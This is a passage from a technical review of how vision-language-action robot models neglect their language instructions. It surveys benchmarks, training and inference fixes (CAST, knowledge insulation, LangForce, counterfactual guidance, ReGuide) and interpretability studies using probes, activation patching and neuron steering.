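where T is the task and S the initial scene. This is close to the conditional entropy H(ℓ | v) that limits how much an instruction can lower the loss, except that it covers only the start of an episode and treats paraphrases as one task. LIBERO's four usual suites average 0.88 bits. Ten of their 40 tasks share the Goal scene, which contributes a quarter of log₂ 10, or 0.83 bits. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) found that eight of the nine scenes in Long have a single task, so the remaining pair adds the other 0.05. RoboFollow's 75 training tasks share six types of scene, which gives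 3.78 bits.

The benchmark scores intent (whether the robot chooses the right behaviour) separately from execution (whether it carries out that behaviour). After training on all 75 tasks, π0.5 had these scores, in percent.

| What the instructions test | Intent, trained tasks | Intent, trained instructions with objects swapped | Intent, new instructions in trained layouts | Execution, new instructions in trained layouts |
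|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 99.1 | 45.5 | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| Object properties and actions | 100.0 | 77.5 | 32.4 | 24.6 |
| Route and orientation | 85.0 | 66.9 | 30.0 | 29.8 |
| Simple logic | 84.1 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 30.4 |

When the instruction was left empty, π0.5's intent scores on trained tasks fell to between 6 and 21 percent, so the model had learned to depend on the words. But it chose the right behaviour much less often on new instructions that recombined familiar attributes in a familiar layout than on trained ones. Its execution scores on the new instructions were only slightly lower than its intent scores, so most of the loss came from choosing the wrong behaviour rather than from poor motor control. More demonstrations per task, more paraphrases and longer training still left a large gap between trained and new instructions in the scenes that tested object properties.

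A small test on a physical robot showed the same pattern. π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 trials with instructions it was trained on and in 6 of 40 with new instructions involving the same objects, although the new tasks may also have been harder.

Training on several tasks per scene therefore stops the model from ignoring the instruction entirely, but it doesn't teach the model to represent the goal separately from the behaviours it has practised. The model mostly uses the instruction to select among those behaviours. The objection that one-task scenes exaggerate how little VLAs use language is correct, but it doesn't explain the RoboFollow results.

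RoboFollow's models are fine-tuned too, on 3,750 episodes, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether broader data would give better results. Other results suggest that it would. π0.7 did much better than its predecessors on the reversed tasks straight after its broad training. In Fang and colleagues' trials with the Rubik's Cube and basketball, π0.5 reached for the named object in 13 of 20 attempts, although its fine-tuning in that scene had covered only the cup. It must have gained that ability in its earlier training and kept it through the narrow fine-tuning.

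Fang and colleagues defend their design by arguing that customers typically fine-tune a VLA on a small set of tasks and expect it to handle other requests as they come up, so its behaviour after narrow fine-tuning is what matters in practice. To measure how much the fine-tuning causes the failures, researchers would have to give the same counterfactual instructions to one model before and after fine-tuning. This is difficult in LIBERO because a model with no training on the simulated arm may not control it well enough for researchers to tell which object it is reaching for.

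## Changes to data, training and inference that make models heed the instruction

If a robot neglects instructions because every demonstration in a scene showed the same task, adding a few demonstrations of other tasks in that scene should help. Researchers have tried this, and they have also tried changing how the network learns or how it calculates each movement. Each fix is based on a hypothesis about what causes the neglect, so its results are also evidence about the cause.

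### A few more demonstrations

Fang and colleagues tried the simplest fix on the physical arm that had taken the tape instead of the mustard. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of a scene's main task and zero, one or two demonstrations of each alternative task. In one scene, the main task was to pick up the middle of three identical cups, and the alternatives were to pick up the left or right cup. In another, the main task was to stack the cups, and the alternatives were to put a cup on a plate or in a basket. The table gives successes in ten trials.

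| Demonstrations of each alternative | Left cup | Right cup | Cup on plate | Cup in basket | Total out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 22 |

Theory predicts an improvement here because the largest reduction in loss the instruction can provide rises from 0 to 0.53 and then 0.82 bits per demonstration. But demonstrations also teach movements, and a robot that has only stacked cups may not know how to drop one into a basket. The three identical cups are a cleaner test because they all need the same grasp, and the improvement was smaller with them, from 0 to 6 successes in 20.

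### Alternative endings for old recordings

Recording extra demonstrations in every scene would be expensive, so *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) generates them from existing recordings. For example, a wheeled robot that drove straight down a walkway past an orange table could also have turned right at the table. CAST adds that alternative to the training data in four steps.

1. Software cuts each recording into short stretches and gives each stretch a simple command, such as "turn left" or "go forward", based only on how the robot moved.
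2. A small network, the atomic policy, learns to carry out these commands from camera images.
3. At the points where one stretch ends and the next begins, a vision-language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) proposes something else the robot could have done. It writes a full instruction, such as "turn right at the orange table", and the matching simple command, "turn right".
4. The atomic policy generates eight steps of movement for that command, and the software attaches them to the recording as an alternative ending.

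The atomic policy has little opportunity to neglect its commands, because the software derives each command from the movement itself. The full instructions then benefit from this. If ℓᵃ is the simple command, a standard result called the data processing inequality gives

I(a; ℓ | v) ≥ I(ℓᵃ; ℓ | v) = H(ℓᵃ | v) − H(ℓᵃ | ℓ, v)

The simple command depends only on the movement, so it can't contain more information about the instruction than the movement does. Pairing one image with several possible endings raises H(ℓᵃ | v), the uncertainty about the command given the image. The uncertainty that remains once the instruction is also known, H(ℓᵃ | ℓ, v), stays near zero as long as each instruction goes with one command. At a junction with equally many left turns, right turns and straight runs, the instruction then gives at least log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of information about the movement. π0.7's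 detailed prompts have a similar purpose, but they describe more precisely what the robot did instead of adding things it could have done.

Glossop and colleagues used 86,000 alternative endings to train a navigation model. They compared it with a model of the same design, trained on the same recordings with a description of each route but no alternatives. They tested both on 27 instructions in office hallways, a kitchen and a park. The model trained with alternatives did 27 percent better. The team also writes that success roughly doubled, which fits if they mean 27 percentage points and the standard model succeeded in about a quarter of its trials. The standard model mostly drove sensibly regardless of the instruction. That was enough for "move between the rows of chairs", because it avoided collisions anyway.

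The team then generated 500,000 alternatives for the recordings in BridgeData V2. If a robot had put corn in a pot and there was also a plate, an alternative might be to put the corn on the plate. On a physical arm, the model trained with alternatives succeeded twice as often as the standard one when there were distracting objects on the table. The standard model often wavered between two plausible targets. Without distractors, the two models did about equally well. We would expect this if the alternatives taught the model to use the instruction without much changing its motor skills.

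These gains came from rather poor labels. Eleven people checked a sample of the navigation data and judged about 70 percent of the alternative instructions correct. Many of the incorrect ones would have made the robot collide with something. CAST also creates no new images, so the training data doesn't show what the robot would see after taking the alternative route. This may be one reason the model's success rate in a hallway fell from 63 percent to about 40 percent when a person walked in front of the robot.

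The alternatives gave the model more training examples as well as new instruction–scene pairings, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the pairings. The pairings are still the best explanation for the improvement, because it appeared only when distractors were present, and extra examples of the old kind are unlikely to have helped only in that case.

### Protecting the backbone

Another possible cause is that learning to move damages the backbone's knowledge of words. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) trace the damage to the action expert, which starts with random weights. Training adjusts the backbone to reduce the action expert's errors, but early on those errors are a poor guide to what the backbone should learn. The researchers found that this made models worse at following commands. In one example, they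 told π0 to put a spoon in a bin, and it grasped a piece of trash instead.

Freezing the backbone would prevent the damage, but their frozen models had a success rate of 0 percent, because a backbone trained only on web data doesn't represent what a robot needs. Their solution is knowledge insulation, which π0.7 also uses. The backbone learns about movement from FAST tokens, and a stop-gradient operation keeps the action expert's errors from changing it. *FineART* (2026) points out that insulation affects only which weights training adjusts, not what the network computes, so the action expert can still use everything the backbone encodes about the word "spoon".

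Driess and colleagues combine this with co-training on ordinary vision-language data and robot planning, much as RT-2's developers mixed web data with robot data. They report that the resulting model trains quickly and handles the spoon correctly. Earlier tests of π0.5 had shown that web data helps a robot select objects from unseen categories.

This is good evidence that damage to the backbone causes some failures, but the damage can't explain all of them. π0.5 learned from FAST tokens before it had an action expert, and Driess and colleagues describe their method as a development of that approach. Yet on LIBERO-CF, π0.5 touched the instructed object hardly more often than π0 did. Its later fine-tuning on LIBERO may have undone some of the protection. More fundamentally, predicting FAST tokens is still imitation, so in a scene with only one demonstrated task, using the instruction doesn't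 improve the predictions of even an intact backbone.

### Training without images

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, remove the shortcut by removing the images. They first trained a small VLA in the usual way on short movements in a named direction, such as "lower the object downward toward the target". They then changed the image but kept the instruction. With the right image, the model moved in the instructed direction in 98 percent of cases. With no image, this fell to 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With an image from a recording of the opposite movement, it was 35 percent, so the model usually followed the image instead of the instruction.

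To make training data without images, the team used a vision-language model to cut 9,560 recordings from DROID into short pieces and describe each movement without mentioning what anything looked like. Human annotators kept 33,116 of the pieces. The team then trained a new model to predict each movement from its description and the robot's joint positions alone, before the usual fine-tuning with images.

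They tested the result on a physical arm in three scenes where only the instruction specified the target, which was one of four buttons, three shelf positions or nine grid cells. The percentages come from 20 trials per task.

| Training before fine-tuning | Press a button | Shelve a book | Place a drink | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 15 | 40 | 38.3 |
| The short pieces with images | 50 | 40 | 55 | 48.3 |
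| The short pieces without images | 85 | 65 | 95 | 81.7 |
| Both kinds mixed | 75 | 85 | 90 | 83.3 |

The second and third rows use the same movements and descriptions, so the large difference between them comes from the images. A policy that moved perfectly but ignored the instruction when choosing its target would average about 23 percent. All four versions scored higher, but the scores don't distinguish between choosing the wrong button and missing the right one. Lin and colleagues also added noise to the camera images, and the versions trained without images held up better, so part of their advantage may be more robust movement.

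The fine-tuning data included every kind of target, so a model that only used the instruction to select a trained task could have passed these tests. The tests also don't show that the model would now follow the instruction when the image is misleading. After training without images, the model moved in the instructed direction in 99 percent of cases, and in 95 percent when the team gave it joint positions from an opposite movement. But the images were masked in both tests, so neither measured the effect of a misleading image.

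### LangForce's two branches

Lian and colleagues leave the recordings alone and change the loss. The stated objective of their method, LangForce, is to increase how much the instruction helps to predict the demonstrated movement. For a single movement, the factorization of the policy puts this gain at

log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

Rewarding it should discourage the vision shortcut.

To estimate both the policy and the vision-only prior with one network, the method adds 64 learned tokens, called latent action queries, and passes only their outputs to the action module. Tokens in this backbone can attend only to earlier tokens. The first branch orders its input as images, instruction, queries, so the queries can use both the images and the instruction. The second branch puts the queries before the instruction, so they can use only the images, and the branch learns the vision-only prior.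 Both branches learn to predict the recorded movement, but errors from the vision-only branch don't change the backbone. The robot runs only the branch with access to the instruction, so the method doesn't slow it down.

The full loss is 0.7 times the first branch's flow-matching loss, plus 0.3 times the second's, minus 0.1 times a likelihood ratio. As printed in the paper, that ratio is

log p(ℓ | v, Q_v) − sg[log p(ℓ | v)]

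where Q_v stands for the queries from the vision-only branch and sg is the stop-gradient operation. This does not match the stated objective. The demonstrated movement a has disappeared, and Lian and colleagues let Q_v stand in for it on the grounds that the queries encode an action. But Q_v is calculated from the images alone, so it can't add any information about the instruction that the images lack. A perfect predictor would make the two terms equal. Training also can't affect the second term, so what the formula rewards is predicting the instruction from the images. Lian and colleagues argue elsewhere in the same paper that this can strengthen the vision shortcut.

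Their own experiments on SimplerEnv help to show where the improvement comes from.

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 55.2% |
| Also trained to predict the instruction from the images | 56.9% |
| With action queries only | 57.5% |
| With queries and two branches, but no likelihood ratio | 61.3% |
| Full LangForce | 66.5% |

A little over half of the gain remains without the ratio. This may be because, as Lian and colleagues argue, learning the dataset's patterns in a separate branch frees the other branch to depend on the instruction. The ratio seems to help too, but not for the reason given in the derivation. The total gain is uncertain. The ordinary model's scores on the four tasks are all multiples of 1/24, and if each comes from 24 trials, the model's average has a standard error of nearly five points.

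SimplerEnv is also a poor test of instruction following, because models can infer the task from its sparse scenes. The physical tests are more relevant. With four vegetables to choose from, LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 trials and the ordinary model in 71, although the training data had 100 demonstrations of each vegetable. With a red block, a colour left out of the demonstrations, LangForce succeeded in 9 of 30 trials, π0.5 in 7 and the ordinary model in 2. Lian and colleagues call collecting more ambiguous scenes the fundamental solution, and present their method as a way to get more out of existing recordings.

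### Amplifying the instruction

A trained model may respond to the word "mustard", but too weakly to overcome its bias toward the tape. Fang and colleagues' counterfactual action guidance strengthens that response while the robot is running. The method is adapted from classifier-free guidance, which makes image generators follow their captions more closely.

The idea follows from the same factorization as before, in which the policy is proportional to p(a | v) · p(ℓ | a, v). To give the instruction more influence, raise the second factor to a power ω greater than 1:

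p(a | v) · p(ℓ | a, v)^ω ∝ p(a | v)^(1−ω) · π(a | v, ℓ)^ω

Now suppose that the vision-only prior and the policy are both bell curves of the same width, centred on the movements a_uncond and a_cond. Then the new distribution is a bell curve centred on

a = a_uncond + ω(a_cond − a_uncond)

Fang and colleagues apply this formula to each predicted chunk of movement. With ω = 1, it gives the ordinary policy. Real policies can have separate peaks for the tape and the mustard, so the formula is a heuristic, as the team says.

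In this example, the tape is on the left and the mustard is on the right. Sideways movement is in centimetres, with left negative and right positive. Given only the images, the model would move 4 cm left. The table shows the effect of guidance on three possible responses to "pick up the mustard".

| Movement with the instruction (ω = 1) | With ω = 1.5 | With ω = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm left | 0.5 cm right | 5 cm right |
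| 4 cm left | 4 cm left | 4 cm left |
| 4 cm right | 8 cm right | 20 cm right |

In the first row, the word moves the arm away from the tape but not far enough, and guidance corrects this. In the second, the word has no effect, so there is nothing to amplify. In the third, the arm was already moving correctly, and guidance makes it overshoot. Fang and colleagues found that too much guidance does make movements less accurate. They settled on a guidance strength of 1.5 for most models and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which depends more on the scene.

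The vision-only movement can come from the same model with its instruction deleted, or from a second model trained without instructions. Using a second model takes about twice the memory but works better for most of the models, probably because a deleted instruction is unfamiliar input to a model trained with instructions. These are the average results on LIBERO-CF with a second model, in percent.

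| Model | Touches the instructed object | Completes the instructed task | Completes the trained task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 → 11.3 | 0.4 → 2.1 | 78.6 → 41.0 |
| π0 | 28.8 → 37.3 | 9.6 → 10.4 | 45.0 → 25.8 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 → 46.3 | 13.2 → 21.7 | 60.9 → 36.2 |
| X-VLA | 37.3 → 41.0 | 13.8 → 17.1 | 39.3 → 31.1 |

The improvement for π0.5 shows that its narrow training had not erased the instruction's influence on movement. But π0.5 still completes the wrong task more often than the right one. Guidance also lowered the values in the last column much more than it raised the others. For OpenVLA-OFT, it prevented the old task in more than a third of trials but added the new one in fewer than 2 percent, so it often disrupts the habit without producing the requested behaviour.

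In image generation, developers usually prepare a model for guidance by randomly deleting captions during training. When Fang and colleagues randomly deleted instructions while training π0.5, its grounding rate on CF-Spatial fell from 39.3 to 9.5 percent. This makes sense if the images nearly always reveal the task, because deleting the instructions then trains the model to act without them. Lin and colleagues' model improved when they deleted the images instead.

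On the physical arm, Fang and colleagues tested π0.5 on twelve instructions for which it had one demonstration or none. With guidance, it went for the right target in 96 of 120 trials, up from 81, and succeeded in 73, up from 46. It no longer took the tape when asked for the mustard, but it still took the middle cup in seven of ten trials when asked for the left one. In the demonstrations for a longer task, the arm put an apple and then a banana on a tray. When the instruction mentioned only the apple, π0.5 went on to the banana in eight of ten trials without guidance and three with it. Fang and colleagues write that success improved in all such longer tasks, but their breakdown shows no gain for pouring a different drink and a drop from five successes to four when the instruction reversed the order of the fruit.

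Guidance also worked well with extra data. In the experiment with zero, one or two demonstrations of each alternative, it raised successes out of 40 from 3 to 8, from 8 to 20 and from 22 to 30, respectively. With no demonstrations, all eight successes came from putting the cup on the plate, and the other three tasks stayed at zero. The instruction may have had no useful effect on those tasks, as in the second row of the example, or the model may have lacked the skills to do them.

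### Residual Semantic Steering

Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, combine nearly the same formula with training on paraphrases. Their steering step works on the scores that the model gives to possible actions:

s(a | v, ∅) + γ · [s(a | v, ℓ) − s(a | v, ∅)]

where ∅ is an empty instruction and γ is greater than 1. For the other part, a language model writes many versions of each instruction, and training averages the loss over them so that the policy depends less on particular words.

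The largest gains from steering come with damaged instructions, and they are hard to interpret as better language use. When the instruction was blank, steering raised π0's success rate on LIBERO from 25.2 to 63.4 percent and π0.5's from 50.1 to 70.5 percent. But when ℓ is blank, the two scores in the brackets should be identical and steering should have no effect, so something else must have changed. Without an instruction, a robot can only guess the task from the scene, and 70.5 percent is close to the most that guessing can achieve. The higher success rates therefore suggest a stronger vision shortcut.

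With reworded instructions in the Goal scene, paraphrase training raised π0's average score from 45.1 to 66.8 percent, while steering alone raised it to 49.3. In the most relevant test, π0.5 had to handle new combinations of familiar objects. The unmodified model averaged 49.7 percent, compared with 48.0 with steering alone and 55.7 with paraphrase training alone. Zhan and colleagues' method is therefore useful for coping with unusual wording, but they provide no evidence that steering helps a robot pursue a new goal.

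### Correcting the target from outside

Guidance fares less well in a comparison by another team. *Correcting Where, Preserving How* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests several repaired models on ten unmodified tasks and 16 built from LIBERO. The 16 tasks change the target object, the destination or the scene, or use an object that no demonstration had moved. ReGuide, in the last two rows, is the team's own method.

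| Model | Unmodified tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.0% | 39.0% |
| π0.5 with counterfactual action guidance | 81.4% | 41.4% |
| APT | 91.4% | 24.4% |
| GuidedVLA | 94.8% | 8.9% |
| π0.5 with ReGuide, exact object positions | 94.2% | 94.5% |
| π0.5 with ReGuide, positions from camera images | – | 87.5% |

Guidance raised scores by 10 to 12.5 points when the target or destination changed, but lowered them with unseen objects and changed scenes. Amplifying the instruction can't correct a failure to recognize an object or its surroundings. APT, which trains the action expert before introducing instructions, succeeded almost only in the Goal scene, where the demonstrations had already covered ten tasks. APT and GuidedVLA are separate models, so their scores don't measure how much each method improved on its own baseline.

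ReGuide corrects π0.5's movements as it runs, without changing the model. A separate component locates the object named in the instruction, and software checks where π0.5's next movements are heading. If they lead to the wrong object, the software moves the gripper near the right one and then returns control to π0.5. It copies the gripper's position from how the demonstrations approached similar objects. On a physical arm, this raised success on recombined tasks and unseen objects from 15 to 90 out of 100 trials.

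These results suggest that π0.5 usually had the skill it needed but applied it to the wrong thing. The software around it also helps with approaching, carrying and releasing objects, so π0.5 accounts for only part of the success. But when Zhang, Liu and colleagues replaced its actions after the handover with a fixed routine of descending and closing the gripper, success in the simulator fell from 94.5 to 38.1 percent.

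This arrangement lets an operator change the goal without changing the skill, but only because the goal no longer depends on how π0.5 processes the sentence. The method also works only for instructions that can be reduced to an object and a destination, so it cannot express "fold it from right to left" or "lift the bottle higher".

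## What happens to the instruction inside the network

ReGuide gets π0.5 to the right object by correcting its movements from outside, so its success doesn't explain why the instruction alone failed. If π0.5 takes the tape when asked for the mustard, the word "mustard" may have had almost no effect inside the network, or it may have steered the arm towards the mustard, but less strongly than the images steered it towards the tape.

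An observer sees the same grasp in both cases. Counterfactual action guidance helps π0.5 on some tasks, so there is probably an instruction signal to amplify at least some of the time. But guidance works on the finished movement, so it doesn't show where in the network the signal is or what form it takes.

### Encoded but not used

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something, such as the requested object, from a network's activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next). Jiang and colleagues found that probes could still identify the instructed target from the activations of policies that mostly went for another object. They also used attention to estimate how much each kind of input contributes to the action tokens. In both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, the instruction tokens contributed less than the images or the robot's state.

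This looks like a signal that is present but outweighed, but the estimate leaves out any information about the instruction that reaches the action tokens through the image tokens. Zhang and colleagues measured that route by changing only the object's name in the instruction and recording how much each image token changed. In π0.5, the tokens covering the two named objects typically changed 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as tokens covering neither. In π0, they changed only about half as much as tokens covering neither. The name therefore reaches the right image tokens in π0.5 but not in π0, which may be why π0.5 sometimes found an object that had moved.

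A successful probe is weak evidence that the instruction guides the robot's movement, because the instruction is one of the network's inputs and different instructions are bound to produce different activations. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang trained probes that identified with over 99 percent accuracy which kind of prompt a VLA had received. Some of the prompts were negated commands, and when the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials. To find out what the movement depends on, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the movement changes.

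### Activation patching

Activation patching compares runs of the network on the same images. Suppose the original instruction mentions "the left plate".

1. In the clean run, the network receives the original instruction, and software saves the activations of every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the network receives an altered instruction, here with "right" in place of "left".
3. In the patched run, the software repeats the corrupted run but replaces one layer's activation with the saved one from the clean run.
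4. The researchers measure how much this swap changed the output.

The effect of layer ℓ is

AcP(ℓ) = M(corrupted run with the clean activation at ℓ) − M(corrupted run)

where M is a number that scores the output. Wulff and Cangelosi use the flow-matching loss, which measures how far the prediction is from the recorded movement. If the error is 0.10 in the clean run, 0.30 in the corrupted run and 0.15 in the patched run, the effect is −0.15. Restoring that one layer has undone three quarters of the damage.

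Every layer needs its own patched run, which is slow in a large network. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all layers from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients:

AP(ℓ) = (a_clean − a_corrupt) · ∇M

Here a_clean and a_corrupt are the layer's activations in the two runs, and ∇M is the slope of the error with respect to those activations in the corrupted run. The estimate is linear, so it can be badly wrong if the error changes nonlinearly between a_corrupt and a_clean.

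A third method, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares representations instead of effects. It measures how much corrupting the instruction changes which inputs a layer represents as similar to one another. A score of 1 means no change. If those similarities change but the robot's movement doesn't, the altered wording reached that layer without influencing the robot.

To find evidence of a separable goal, researchers would have to do more than show that some layer matters. They would copy the representation of "pick up the mustard" from one scene into another where the mustard is in a different place and the instruction names a different object. If the robot then picked up the mustard from its new position, the representation would be working as a goal. If the representation were only a task selector, the arm would go to the mustard's old position. If the robot were acting on a vision-only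 habit, the copied representation would have no effect.

### Reversed directions and missing objects

Wulff and Cangelosi applied all three methods to the action modules of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, using versions of both models fine-tuned on LIBERO's Long suite. They randomly sampled 10,000 of the roughly 101,000 time steps in the suite's recorded demonstrations. They corrupted the instructions in five ways: replacing words with synonyms, replacing words with more general terms ("fruit" for "apple"), reversing directions, substituting objects that appear in no LIBERO scene, and deleting the whole instruction.

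Both models reacted weakly to abstract wording and absent objects, strongly to empty instructions, and most strongly to reversed directions. The effects appeared in different places in the two models.

| | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the effects are concentrated | The earliest layers, around layer 6, and after layer 12 (of 18) | Layers 0 to 10 (of 32), rising and falling with the cross-attention layers |
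| Layers that react most to reversed directions | Layer 1 | Layers 3, 5 and 7 |
| Verbs or nouns | Slightly more sensitive to verbs | More sensitive to nouns |
| Change in representations (CKA) | Small, and visible only for empty instructions and reversed directions | Larger, but small for reversed directions |
| Correlation between attribution and activation patching | 0.09 | 0.95 |

The last row undermines the detailed map of π0.5, because most of it came from attribution patching. In several layers, attribution patching estimated that reversing a direction had almost no effect, while activation patching found a large one. Activation patching on selected layers did confirm that early layers matter in both models.

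In GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym. If the network relied on the noun to find its target, the absent object's name should have had a much larger effect. But nearly every scene in the Long suite has only one task, so the images make the noun largely redundant. Many of the randomly sampled moments also come after the arm has started moving toward an object, when the instruction adds little. These results therefore don't show how either model would respond to the noun at the start of an ambiguous scene.

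The strong reaction to directions also calls for some caution, because Wulff and Cangelosi had to leave out instructions with no direction to reverse and so didn't compare directions with nouns and verbs on the same set of frames. The size of the effects is easier to interpret than their sign. By their formula, a negative effect means that restoring the right instruction reduced the error, as we would expect from a network that uses its instructions. Wulff and Cangelosi instead treat negative effects in late layers as a puzzle and suggest that later parts of the network compensate for disturbed input.

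A more basic limit is that the study scores every prediction against the original demonstration. If "left" becomes "right", a robot that correctly turns the other way will get a large error, and so will one that the change merely confuses. Wulff and Cangelosi acknowledge that they measured whether language influences the action, not whether the model interprets the language correctly. They suggest letting the robot act on the altered instruction, or scoring its predictions against the movement that instruction calls for.

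### Playing one task back during another

Grant and colleagues let robots act on altered activations in more than 420,000 mostly simulated episodes, using five VLAs and one policy without language. In their main experiment, they recorded the action expert's activations while π0.5 did one task. They then ran π0.5 on another task in a different scene and, at every step, replaced the activations in the action expert's last two layers with the recorded ones.

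The robot's movements resembled the recorded task more than the current one in 99.6 percent of 1,968 episodes, and it completed the current task in only 2.6 percent. Random activations of the same size also disrupted the robot, but they made its movements resemble the recorded task no more often than chance. The effect was weaker in SmolVLA (52.1 percent) and GR00T N1.5 (57.0 percent).

The team repeated the test on a physical arm with a fine-tuned π0.5. When they injected the recording for one task, the arm attempted that task instead of the instructed one in all 26 trials. With the two tasks swapped, it did so in 18 of 26. They then moved the object used in the recorded task by 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and closed its gripper there, on empty air or on a block that was in the way. Grant and colleagues conclude that VLAs learn motor programs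 tied to fixed coordinates.

The experiment's design nearly guaranteed this result. Overwriting the last two layers before the output at every step leaves the current images almost no way to influence the movement. According to the team's appendix, if the random starting noise is also the same, the patched model outputs exactly the recorded action. The team reused the noise on the physical arm, so the arm was in effect replaying old commands, which lead to the old position however the model originally located the object. Without the injection, the same π0.5 reached for the object in its new place. Tests that change the instruction or the scene without altering the network, like those by Zhang and colleagues, are better evidence that models tie objects to positions.

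### Setting a goal without words

A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to the test for a separable goal, because it changes the representation of the instruction and leaves the action expert alone. Grant and colleagues first measured how activations in the language pathway differ between the true instruction and a meaningless string of function words. They then gave the model the meaningless string, added the difference at one layer, and let the rest of the network run as usual. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the robot completed the chosen task. SmolVLA's tasks came from the Object suite and the other models' from the Goal suite.

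| Model | True instruction | Filler | Filler with the edit | Filler with a random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5 | 91 | 3 | 93 | 10 |
| π0.5 | 93 | 8 | 75 | 4 |
| X-VLA | 96 | 2 | 56 | 3 |
| SmolVLA | 92 | 0 | 52 | 0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 20 | 27 | 20 |

In π0.5, applying the same shift to the activations at every word of the instruction was enough. The edit worked at layers 2 and 5 of the backbone but not at layers 9 and 13, so π0.5 seems to process the instruction in its early layers. The other models in the table needed a different shift at each word. The edit had little effect on OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate language pathway.

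This is good evidence that four of the models have a compact internal signal for the task, and that their skills stay intact when someone sets the signal artificially. But the team calculated each edit in the scene where they used it, for a task the model could already do there, so a model that only selects among tasks it has learned would also pass. They also point out that the edit only had to supply a missing signal, and they did not test whether it could override a competing instruction. The missing experiment is to use the "wine bottle" edit from one scene in another where the bottle stands elsewhere.

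*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) uses activation patching to trace the signal further in π0.5 and two other VLAs, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot. The meaning of the instruction appears early, at the noun. Information about where things are appears at later text tokens, and in π0.5 also at the image tokens. The action expert then uses this information through a narrow band of middle-to-late layers. This fits the results of the early edits, since a change at layer 2 can spread before the action expert uses it. It is harder to reconcile with the strong effects that Wulff and Cangelosi found in the earliest layers of π0.5's action expert.

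### Steering by single neurons

Other researchers have tried to change a robot's behaviour by turning up a few chosen neurons. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked at the feed-forward part of each layer, whose output is a weighted sum:

FFN(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · wᵢ

Neuron i adds a fixed vector wᵢ, and the input x determines only that vector's weight, fᵢ(x). Comparing wᵢ with the model's vocabulary shows which words the neuron promotes. One neuron in π0 promotes "tough", "strength" and "strong". Such patterns were about as common in π0 as in its backbone before robot training, and further fine-tuning mainly changed the tokens for actions. Robot training evidently leaves much of the backbone's vocabulary in place, even in models that don't output words.

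To steer a model, the team picked a group of neurons that promote a word such as "slow" and fixed their weights at a high value. In simulation, OpenVLA's gripper moved 27.7 percent further on average with "fast" neurons active than with "slow" ones. For a test on a physical arm, they fine-tuned π0-FAST on 75 demonstrations of putting a toy penguin in a basket. The penguin was carried low, at medium height or high, but the instruction was always the same. Activating six "low" neurons produced the lowest paths of any condition. Activating six random neurons made little difference, and adding the word "low" to the instruction had less effect than activating the "low" neurons.

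The opposite edits, which activated the "high" or "fast" neurons, had little effect on the arm's behavior. The comparison with prompt wording is also a little unfair, because the prompts were ungrammatical ("low place penguin in basket") and no training label had mentioned height. In the speed test on the physical arm, the team compared the movements that each version predicted but executed only those of the unedited model.

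Editing height and speed changes how the robot does a task but not its goal. The training data for the speed test included both a blue and a white plate, and switching the plate from inside the network would have been a more relevant test. Grant and colleagues cite later work that comes closer to this, in which Swann and colleagues used internal features of π0.5 to influence which object a physical arm chose when the instruction was empty.

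### Blending two trained tasks

The most suggestive evidence of reusable skills comes from π0. In *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, Li (2025) ran the model on 20 demonstrations of each task and recorded the activations at the words of the instruction in every layer except the last. Li averaged these activations over all time steps and called the result the task's text latent. To test whether it captures the task, Li replaced the instruction with blank spaces and added the text latent to the activations. The table gives success rates in percent.

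| Input to π0 | Object | Goal | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 98 | 95 | 97 |
| Blank instruction | 28 | 16 | 23 |
| Blank instruction and text latent | 94 | 82 | 81 |

Li then combined tasks. π0 had learned one task that moves the cream cheese into a bowl and another that moves the bowl onto a cabinet, but it failed every time when told to put the cream cheese on the cabinet. Li's method blends the text latents of the two trained tasks, T₁ and T₂, while the robot moves. With its terms collected, the formula for the activations h at the words of the new instruction is

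h ← h + (1 − 2α)(T₁ − T₂)

where α rises steadily from 0 to 1. At the start, the edit pushes the network towards the first task and away from the second. Halfway through it has no effect, and by the end it pushes the other way. With this edit, the robot put the cream cheese on the cabinet in ten out of ten trials.

Li tested the method on 20 such combinations, with ten trials each. Each combination paired a grasping place and a destination that had both occurred in training, but not together. Half the tasks were based on the Goal suite and half on the Spatial suite.

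| Method | Goal-based | Spatial-based | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 with the new instruction | 2% | 16% | 9% |
| π0 with the two trained instructions, one after the other | 72% | 66% | 69% |
| π0 with the new instruction and blending | 85% | 81% | 83% |
| π0 with a blank instruction and blending | 33% | 18% | 25% |

OpenVLA-OFT, π0-FAST and another VLA, UniVLA, succeeded in at most 21 percent of trials with the new instruction.

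Li takes the sharp drop with a blank instruction as a sign that the words of the new instruction matter. But the 25 percent may instead reflect an incomplete signal. The edit adds only the difference between the two text latents, so whatever they have in common cancels out. Blank spaces can't supply that common part the way the words of a real instruction can.

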